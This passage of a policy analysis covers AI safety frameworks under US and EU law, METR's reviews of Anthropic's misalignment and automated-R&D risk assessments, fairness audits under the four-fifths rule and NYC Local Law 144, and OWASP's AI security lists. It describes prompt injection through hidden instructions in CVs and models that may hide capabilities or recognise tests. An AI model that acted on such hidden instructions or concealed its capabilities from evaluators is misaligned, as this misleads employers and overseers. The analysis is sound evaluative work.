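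Alder's lawyers will probably suggest raising the threshold to 50 per cent, or adding a clause that lets management make exceptions. In California, Alder could do either the day before the release and publish its justification up to 30 days later. The fine gives Alder little reason to make either change, because a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and much less for the leading developers. Alder probably worries more about headlines saying it broke a safety promise. Birch can avoid both the fine and such headlines by promising less.

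An attorney general could still argue that Birch has failed to publish a compliant document, because a framework with no identifiable thresholds doesn't cover the required topics. This argument is stronger in New York, which requires a detailed description, than in California, where Birch can say that flexible judgement is its approach.

The ban on false statements also limits what Birch can gain from a vague framework. If Birch announces that its safeguards survived 100 hours of attacks when they did not, it has made a false statement whatever its framework contains. California also protects employees responsible for safety who report a violation. But general reassurances are hard to prove false, and employees can make a complaint more easily when they can point to a specific rule.

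### Revisions, publicity and competition

Developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons that have changed since the company's previous report. Such changes don't necessarily weaken a framework, because a threshold that looked sensible two years ago may now measure the wrong thing. In that case, a law that froze the threshold would be worse than one that let the company correct it.

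The publication rule is supposed to help readers tell whether a company is correcting its framework or weakening it. If Alder raises its threshold just before a release, journalists, rivals and its own staff can read the justification and judge it. This should deter some of the more embarrassing changes, but it works best when the earlier version was clear enough for readers to see what changed, which is hard if Birch replaces one vague sentence with another.

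Competition could make developers' safety rules stricter or looser. A bank or hospital choosing a model might prefer the developer with the stricter rules, especially if its insurer asks about them. But developers also worry about rivals with looser rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even with those conditions, the least careful developer can give the others a reason to loosen their rules.

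### The EU's code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, can rely on a code of practice drafted by outsiders to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Following the code gives them a weaker legal benefit than the presumption of conformity.

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups and write the code, and about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

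That chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, so the companies still set many of their own thresholds. But it specifies more of what the framework must contain than the American laws do. Developers have to define levels of risk, explain in advance what would make a risk acceptable, and send the framework to the AI Office, which can ask questions about it. Birch's single sentence about proportionate mitigations would not meet these requirements. The possible fine is also larger. A breach of the Act's duties on general-purpose models can cost a company 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is 15 times the share of revenue that California can take for one violation from a company at the state's revenue threshold.

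Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, still complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs while civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak. The developers' expertise was a reason to consult them, but they also had bargaining power that equal access to the chairs would not have removed. Signing was voluntary, so the chairs had to write a code that the companies would accept, and Meta still refused to sign. Independent drafting probably made the code more demanding than anything the companies would have written alone, but they still had more influence over it than other participants did.

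### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The American laws depend on someone being able to judge a developer's safety claims. The best public test of this so far involves Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 covers three threats: misalignment (models acting on aims their developer didn't intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

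Anthropic organises the misalignment section much like a safety case, with numbered claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that other safeguards would probably limit the damage. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

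In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

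A correct conclusion based on a weak argument is a poor basis for the next decision. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do very much, that reassurance stops being valid as models improve, and a method that can't detect higher risk won't show when this has happened. The Nimrod's long flying record had given the same kind of reassurance.

The criticism doesn't show that Anthropic broke any law. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments, but it doesn't separately require the assessments to be convincing. If Anthropic believed the report's conclusion on reasonable grounds, the report would not count as a false statement merely because its evidence was thin.

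A second review shows how much room a threshold can leave for judgement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data when it made this assessment. If reviewers with that much information can say only that a crossing is plausible, an attorney general will have trouble proving that a developer ignored one.

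Outside review can still improve a company's text. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review that took account of planned changes, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly.

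These reviews have weaker terms than an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. For the November review, Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether that affected the findings.

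Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough for that role. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The October review, published a month later, is decent evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but Anthropic remains free to ignore the criticism. The Illinois law would help with some of this by requiring developers to undergo an audit and publish the report. But its independence rule covers financial interests, so friendships and shared offices would not disqualify an auditor.

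The larger problem is that an auditor in Illinois could give a clean report to a company whose risk assessment METR would find inadequate. METR asked whether the risk was low and whether Anthropic's evidence established it, while the Illinois auditor will check whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. Birch would probably have an easier audit than Alder. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier model safety. Unless the state intervenes, audit firms and developers will probably write them.

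## Vendor toolkits and the four-fifths rule

Most companies that use AI are too small to write a safety framework or keep an expert on a standards committee. When a customer or regulator asks them to show that their software is fair, they can download or buy a toolkit, a package of code, forms or guidance that breaks the job into steps. Some toolkits also supply the pass mark that laws and standards don't specify. For selection rates, it is nearly always the 80 per cent threshold from the American four-fifths rule.

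### Libraries, templates and platforms

Most fairness-metric libraries are free. IBM publishes AI Fairness 360, Microsoft publishes Fairlearn, and the recruitment-software company pymetrics published Audit-AI. A data scientist loads the decisions of the software being tested and each applicant's group, and the library calculates selection rates, error rates and the ratios between them. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) reports at least 600,000 downloads of such toolkits by February 2022, although one user can account for many downloads.

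Google's Model Cards are documentation templates in which developers record what a model is for and how well it performs. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit helps a team identify the people its product could hurt, and a small program called Deon generates an ethics checklist for a data project.

Compliance platforms are commercial products that collect evidence once and match it to several laws and standards. *Best EU AI Act compliance tools for enterprise AI programs in 2026* (Whitenack, 2026) compares five of them on the website of Prediction Guard, which sells one of the five and puts it first. According to this comparison, Credo AI offers ready-made "policy packs" for the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and OneTrust covers those three plus data protection law. Prediction Guard publishes tables that match its own features to NIST's four functions and to OWASP's numbered security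 risks.

Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, studied 27 AI ethics toolkits that they found in a 2021 search. Technology companies had written or co-written 16 of them. Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual data scientists and engineers. Many also included instructions to consult the people the software would affect, but gave little guidance on how to find them or what to do if managers had other priorities. Wong and colleagues chose the toolkits for variety, so their counts don't describe the whole market even at that time, and few of the 27 resembled today's compliance platforms.

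### From questionnaire to report

Suppose the hiring vendor subscribes to a platform with the features Whitenack describes. The work might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Does it touch the software's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The vendor registers the ranking model and its version | No |
| Questionnaire | Staff answer questions about its purpose, customers and applicants, and the platform labels it high-risk | No |
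| Requirements | The platform loads items from each law and standard and merges those that overlap | No |
| Documents | Staff upload policies, minutes and a description of the training data | No |
| Bias test | A fairness library compares selection rates in past rankings and returns 0.70 for women | Yes |
| Sign-off | A manager accepts the result or orders a repair | Only if the manager orders a repair |
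| Reports | The platform writes a report for each law or standard | No |
| Monitoring | The platform logs live rankings and may repeat the test | Yes, if it repeats the test |

The paperwork steps have some use. An inventory will find some software that a company has forgotten it uses and therefore can't test. Reusing one test for several laws also saves the vendor from paying for the same work three times. But an employer who receives three reports may think the vendor has checked its software three times. If the vendor ran the bias test on unrepresentative CVs, all three reports are wrong in the same way.

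Whitenack writes that the AI Act requires technical capabilities and "not checkbox compliance exercises". Yet the article's five criteria for choosing a platform concern how it maps risks to evidence, generates technical files and supports the assessment workflow, where it keeps logs, and how it aligns with named frameworks. A platform could do well on all five without detecting a biased ranking. Whitenack also urges readers to act before an August 2026 deadline. Two months after the article's last update, legislators postponed that deadline.

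If the platform compares the 0.70 with a threshold, somebody has to choose the threshold, and the easiest choice is the one already in the library.

### How a rule of thumb became a default

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC has called this "merely a rule of thumb". The rule suits an agency that has to monitor many employers and has little time for each.

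Watkins and colleagues trace how computer scientists changed the four-fifths rule. Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even without intending it. In 2015 a much-cited paper by Michael Feldman and others defined a data set as having "disparate impact" if the ratio between two groups' selection rates was 0.8 or less. The agencies behind the rule "generally" treat a low ratio as evidence of a problem, but the paper made it the definition. The paper also applied its formula to any yes-or-no decision about people, including those outside employment, and compared everyone with the majority group instead of the group with the highest rate.

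Changing the comparison group can reverse a result. Suppose software selects 30 per cent of the majority group, 40 per cent of a second group and 26 per cent of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.87 when compared with the majority, which passes the four-fifths test. The guidelines require comparison with the group that has the highest rate, which lowers the ratio to 0.65 and fails the test.

Six of the seven toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed suggested an 80 per cent threshold. Audit-AI's documentation described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". In Aequitas, an audit would "pass" if a ratio lay between 0.8 and 1.25, and the toolkit applied the same range to other measures, such as false-positive rates. IBM used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. Fairlearn, the seventh, suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who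 had looked for one there and, finding none, had taken 80 per cent from IBM's toolkit.

In a disparate impact lawsuit, the plaintiff has to choose a suitable comparison population, show a statistical disparity and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the employer's needs. Watkins and colleagues say that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, and that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

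They go further and call the ratio "irrelevant" to such a finding, which seems too strong. A ratio of 0.70 can attract a regulator's attention, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want to know about it. But the ratio can't show whether a screening device meets the test that Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, puts at the centre of the law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks of any such device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

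The rule may soon lose much of its official standing. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects alone. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the EEOC says this would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Rescission wouldn't remove disparate impact from the Civil Rights Act, which only Congress can amend. It also wouldn't change the libraries, so a vendor in Portugal could keep testing its software against the American threshold after the EEOC had abandoned it.

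### Where the ratio goes wrong

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. The usual remedy is to calculate z, the gap between two selection rates divided by the standard error of that gap:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only about one time in twenty.

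| | Larger employer | Smaller employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 120 of 200 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Women selected | 73 of 150 (48.7%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Ratio | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Four-fifths rule | Pass | Fail |
| z | About 2.1 | About 1.0 |
| Statistically significant | Yes | No |

At the larger employer, 193 of 350 applicants succeed, so p is 0.551 and the standard error is 0.054. The gap of 0.113 is 2.1 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, yet this employer passes the four-fifths rule. The smaller employer fails the rule with a gap that could easily be due to chance. If it had selected one more woman, it would have passed with a ratio of exactly 0.8.

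Replacing the ratio with a significance test would create the opposite problem. If software selects 50 per cent of 20,000 men and 49 per cent of 20,000 women, z is about 2.0 and the gap is statistically significant, though few people would call it serious. It makes sense to report the ratio, the test result and the numbers of applicants together.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the vendor counts. Software that puts forward 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.70. The same software rejects 70 per cent of men and 79 per cent of women, and dividing the smaller of those rates by the larger gives 0.89. A library computes the right ratio only if the user correctly labels which outcome is the good one.

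An employer can also get a good ratio by hiring at random. With enough applicants, a lottery would produce a ratio close to 1, but the people hired might not be able to do the job. The hiring vendor could use a lottery for only some applicants. If it has equal numbers of men and women, ranks half of each group as before and draws lots for the rest at the same overall rate, it will select 27.75 per cent of men and 23.25 per cent of women. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.84, although the ranking is as biased as before. Many toolkits offer a more sophisticated "disparate impact remover", which alters the data to improve the ratio. Watkins and colleagues object that this equates passing the formula with removing discrimination.

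### New York City's audits

New York City wrote this calculation into law, but without the threshold. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), in force since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists employers' duties to have an independent auditor test the software every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that they use the software. The auditor calculates ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 can still comply with this law, although it may be violating another law.

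In principle, the audits do test behaviour. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could locate up to November 2024 and found that many gave little information about how the software treated real applicants. The law permits test data where an auditor lacks enough real data, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit has the same flaw as the lottery, since it will tend to show equal treatment whatever the software does. For software that gives scores, auditors compare how many people in each group score above the median, which is of little use for judging an employer that interviews only the top ten.

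Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an employer selects half of its male applicants and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women the software rejected, the women's rate falls to 90 of 250 and the ratio to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the published ratios could fall below 0.8 under a worst-case assumption like this one, and 28 per cent under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing information had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked this information for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

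Whether the published results look reassuring or worrying depends on whether one counts ratios or audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a later and larger collection, found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of audits. These findings are compatible, because the earlier study had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each, and if low ratios occurred at random at the rate of nine in 386, about half of such reports would contain at least one. For the same reason, software that treats everyone alike will sometimes fail one of 30 comparisons, especially where a group is small.

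### Whether missing audits mean evasion

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law lets them decide whether it applies. Their software is covered if they rely on its score alone, give the score more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same ranking software. One gives the score 40 per cent of the weight and two other factors 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30 per cent and two other factors 35 per cent each, so it doesn't. An applicant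 can't see the difference. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one.

The researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing document. Some are innocent. The employer may have no such software, or may send its notices by email. Others would be breaches. The employer may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and withheld it. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs, which is a lawful way to avoid an audit.

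Some employers also appear to have evaded the law. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to post them. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the software. Employers have a clear motive not to publish, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could help a plaintiff in a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. If they meant that most tools have at least one low ratio, their claim is close to what the published audits show, even though only nine of 386 ratios were low.

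The city did little to find out. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know exists. In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit.

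These figures make it hard to believe that lawful discretion explains all the silence, but 32 companies are too few to say how much of it is evasion. The city could learn more by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses such software and, if it claims an exemption, how much weight it gives the score. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. This would help, but it would miss employers that claim to be exempt. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

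### What small firms would do without toolkits

The best argument for toolkits is that many small firms would otherwise measure nothing. A hiring start-up without a statistician can run a free library in an afternoon and find that its ranking favours men. It may misunderstand what a ratio of 0.70 means in law, but it now has a reason to investigate. A template can also help if it makes somebody record that the training CVs came only from office workers.

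Automation can also make audits cheaper, and the people who build the software learn where the law is vague. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their company, Eticas, built to run New York's tests. They report problems with the data, the choice of groups and the ratios. As vendors, they have an interest in selling a fuller audit, but Gerchick and colleagues independently found several of the same problems.

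Leaving the threshold out, as Fairlearn did, is more accurate but doesn't help a user who has to decide whether to release the software. A library could keep 80 per cent as a signal to investigate and show beside it the number of applicants, the significance test and the amount of missing data. It could also prompt the user for evidence that the ranking predicts performance in the job. These changes would take little code, but gathering that evidence would take the firm much more work.

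Small firms also have the least data, so their ratios are the most likely to mislead them. New York lets employers pool their data with others that use the same software, which makes the results less subject to chance. But an employer can then post an audit that includes hardly any of its own applicants, and a good average across 50 employers can hide one employer that uses the software badly.

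## The OWASP top-ten lists for AI security

The hiring vendor's third document is the OWASP list, with a tick beside each of ten security risks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that released its first top ten, for web applications, in 2003. OWASP (2013) described the goal as raising awareness "by identifying some of the most critical risks facing organizations". An awareness list like this has no pass mark, so strictly speaking nobody can comply with it, but many organisations still ask for compliance.

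### How an awareness list became a requirement

OWASP tried to prevent people from using its top-ten list as a standard. Andrew van der Stock, who wrote the 2007 edition, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that he had put a warning at the front: "This is not a standard; please don't use it as such". People used it as one anyway, and a decade later OWASP (2017) acknowledged that the list had become "the de facto application security standard". In its guidance on using the list, OWASP still calls it "primarily an awareness document" and says that anyone who wants to write or test code by it should treat it as "the bare minimum and just a starting point".

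Part of the pressure to use the list came from organisations that others have to satisfy. In 2013 OWASP named the payment-card industry's security standard and the US Federal Trade Commission among those that referred to it. A shop that wants to accept cards has to follow the card industry's rules, so even a passing reference in those rules gives its developers a commercial reason to work through the ten risks. Security firms can then present the reference as an obligation. SecureLayer7, for example, writes that "payment card standards require it", whereas OWASP said only that the standard referred to the list.

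Forms for suppliers have a similar effect. Organisations that handle patient data for the English health service, including its suppliers, complete a security self-assessment. NHS Digital's *OWASP top 10 vulnerabilities*, a guide to that assessment, calls the list a good starting point but also tells organisations to talk to their web developers "to assure compliance". The request eventually reaches people like ryarmst, who tests software by trying to break into it. In *OWASP Top 10*, ryarmst writes that prospective clients often ask for work "according to an OWASP Top 10 Methodology". The tester accepts these requests even though no such methodology exists.

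A manager could easily read some of OWASP's own wording as an instruction to comply. Wichita State University's *OWASP Top Ten Security Risks*, for example, repeats OWASP's advice that "companies should adopt this document".

For organisations that want a standard, OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard, which lists the protections software should have in terms a tester can check. Many entries in the top ten can't be checked this way. According to OWASP, "insecure design", from the 2021 web list, is beyond most forms of testing, and the only way to check whether a company monitors its systems effectively is to interview staff and look at how they handled past incidents. Because no tool can cover the whole top ten, OWASP discourages vendors of security tools from claiming that theirs do.

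### How OWASP ranks the risks of language models

OWASP published its first top ten for applications built on large language models in 2023, and a second edition, labelled 2025, in November 2024. Practitioners chose and ranked the risks by vote. They had little other evidence to use, because the risks were still theoretical when the project began, as its founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs.

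The third edition, published in August 2026, was the first to use incident data, which made up a quarter of the weighting, with the vote making up the rest. The project's leaders kept the vote dominant because they didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

OWASP's (2026) announcement mentioned only "thousands" of incidents, and two figures now circulate. Wilson explained both to ReversingLabs. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Its classifiers, programs that read and sort the records, could assign 6,639 of them to a risk. The other 1,075, about 14 per cent, were too vague. The ranking therefore uses the smaller number, as Constantin (2026) correctly reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, but CyberSaint's *What is the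 OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* attaches the 25 per cent weight to all 7,714.

The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data. It finished seventh, up from ninth.

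A weighted average of ranks would not have produced the published order. Prompt injection could have averaged no better than 3.5 (three quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). Sensitive information disclosure, which came second overall, ranked similarly in the vote and the data, so it would have averaged about 2 and taken first place. OWASP presumably combined scores rather than ranks, which would let a big lead in the vote offset a low score in the data.

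OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners had overestimated the risk or if victims hadn't noticed the attacks. Invicti goes too far in concluding that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working". Wilson himself thinks attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

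Reported incidents are a biased sample for other reasons too. People can only record the incidents they notice. When an applicant's hidden instruction works, the applicant just looks like a strong candidate and the employer has nothing to report, whereas anyone who knows the subject can spot a chatbot's false statement. Companies can also fix flaws in their own systems without disclosing them. Sorting the incidents adds further uncertainty, because one attack can involve several risks. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant leak personal data, a classifier might file the incident under disclosure, so prompt injection may rank low partly because its consequences are easier to see than its cause. The counts don't show how many systems were exposed to each risk, so they aren't rates.

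The voters have their own biases. Wilson is a senior executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises reading his views on the list with that in mind. Some of the project's sponsors sell AI security and benefit when customers worry about the risks their products address. Security specialists may also have ranked misinformation low because they consider wrong answers someone else's job. The incident data is flawed, but it gives the project a way to notice such biases.

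### The 2026 list

The examples in this table show what each risk could look like in hiring software.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A CV contains a hidden instruction to rank its author first |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The software tells one applicant about another's salary |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | An assistant that only has to read applications can also delete them |
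| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The vendor builds on a model that somebody has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Somebody plants misleading examples in the training data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | An attacker sends applications designed to run up the vendor's computing bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The software invents a gap in somebody's employment, and the recruiter believes it |
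| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | An applicant gets the software to reveal its scoring instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search by meaning through one employer's files returns another employer's documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The recruiter's browser runs code that the model wrote into a summary |

Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. It rose from sixth to third as companies adopted agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Invicti calls this the biggest climb on the list, although unbounded consumption rose four places. The vote and the incident data agreed closely about excessive agency, so the voters' commercial interests are not needed to explain its rise.

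Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the new ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security flaws, and that restricting it will make it less secure. This is a fair warning against removing useful permissions, but the entry is about permissions that the job doesn't require, such as permission to delete applications when an assistant only has to rank them.

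The ranks are relative, so they are a poor guide to whether a risk is growing or shrinking. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last even though OWASP widened what it covers. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". A vendor that divides its security budget by rank could easily conclude, wrongly, that a risk has shrunk because its rank fell.

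OWASP (2025) released a separate top ten for agents in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. Its entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse and rogue agents. Invicti explains that the older list covers models used as a component of an application, while the newer one covers models that take actions, and that OWASP considers neither complete without the other. If the hiring vendor adds an agent that emails applicants and books interviews, completing only the older list will leave many of the agent's risks unexamined.

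A question about "the OWASP top ten" on a form could therefore refer to any of at least three lists, in any edition. Even OWASP's website was briefly unclear about which edition of the language-model list was the latest. Eric (2026) found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that on 12 August the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, while the 2026 edition was available elsewhere on the site.

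### What a tick beside prompt injection can mean

Existing defences make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but none stops it completely. A tick beside the prompt injection entry therefore can't honestly mean the vendor has solved the problem, and the list doesn't specify what else a tick should mean.

A vendor's claim to have addressed prompt injection might mean only that it has installed a filter. An auditor can confirm in minutes that the filter is there, but will learn little from this about how well it works. A filter designed for English chat messages, for example, could miss an instruction in a Portuguese CV.

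It might mean the vendor ran a test. Suppose the vendor put 300 known hidden instructions into CVs and none changed the ranking. This is useful evidence, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). If 100 applicants for a popular job hide instructions in their CVs, a failure rate of 1 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The estimate also applies only to instructions like the ones the vendor tried.

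The most informative tick would stand for a measured failure rate against an adaptive attacker, someone who sees which attempts fail and changes tactics. To measure this, the vendor must decide how much the attacker knows about the software, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as success, such as moving an unsuitable applicant into the top ten. The result depends heavily on these choices. An applicant usually gets one attempt per job and no explanation afterwards, while somebody with their own access to the software could try thousands of wordings and publish the best one. For the same software, a vendor could accurately report a very low failure rate against the first attacker and a high one against the second.

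OWASP's main advice to developers in the 2026 edition is to stop "trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. A tick could therefore also mean that the vendor has limited the damage. This makes good sense for an agent with access to valuable files, but it helps less with hiring software. An applicant who fools the software needs no extra permissions, because the damage is the wrong ranking itself, and the employer can limit that damage only by relying less on the software.

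### The AI lists as compliance documents

Vendors already present the AI lists as something to show an auditor. CyberSaint writes that security teams use them to "document AI risk for auditors and boards". *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from the security-testing firm Citadelo, turns the latest edition into a checklist. One item is the question of whether an agent needs each of its tools, and another is the requirement that the agent can never do more than the person using it. A company that worked through the checklist carefully would probably end up safer. But a company could also answer the question about tools in a meeting, without looking at what the agent can actually do.

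OWASP has made this use easier. The 2026 edition includes an appendix that matches the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A separate crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in other frameworks. These tables save work, but a match shows only that two documents cover the same subject, not that work done for one would satisfy the other.

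OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a 384-page guide to AI security, is much closer to formal standards than the top-ten lists are. OWASP says it shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The project also advertises a certification. If the European Commission cites the EU standard, ideas that began with volunteers could help give companies a presumption of conformity with the Act. Relying on that standard would be more defensible than treating a top-ten list as one, because a European standard must first go through a public enquiry and the Commission's review.

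### Attention, vocabulary and what drops from view

Short lists remain popular because people read them. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours, and few of those readers would have started with a 384-page document. Van der Stock told Pivot Point Security that the web list was meant to give beginners a "rough map" of "the places you're most likely to get mugged in".

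To test the value of such a list, Eric, who was writing a series on the security of language models, wrote down the risks he considered most important before opening the 2026 edition: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information. These corresponded to four of the ten entries. He had not thought of five others, including tampered components, poisoned data and misinformation. One person's experience proves little, but the list made him aware of risks he had missed, as it is meant to, even though he already knew the field.

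The lists also give people a shared vocabulary, which is useful even if nobody uses them as checklists. If the employer's lawyer, the vendor's engineer and an outside tester all know what "prompt injection" means, the lawyer can ask for test results on it without first describing the attack.

Treating a category as a test causes problems. "Supply chain" covers every model, data set and piece of software that the vendor got from someone else, and no single check could test them all. An employer can partly address this by asking for the evidence behind each tick, including the software version tested, the date and the number of failures. A vendor that has only a filter or a policy would then have to say so.

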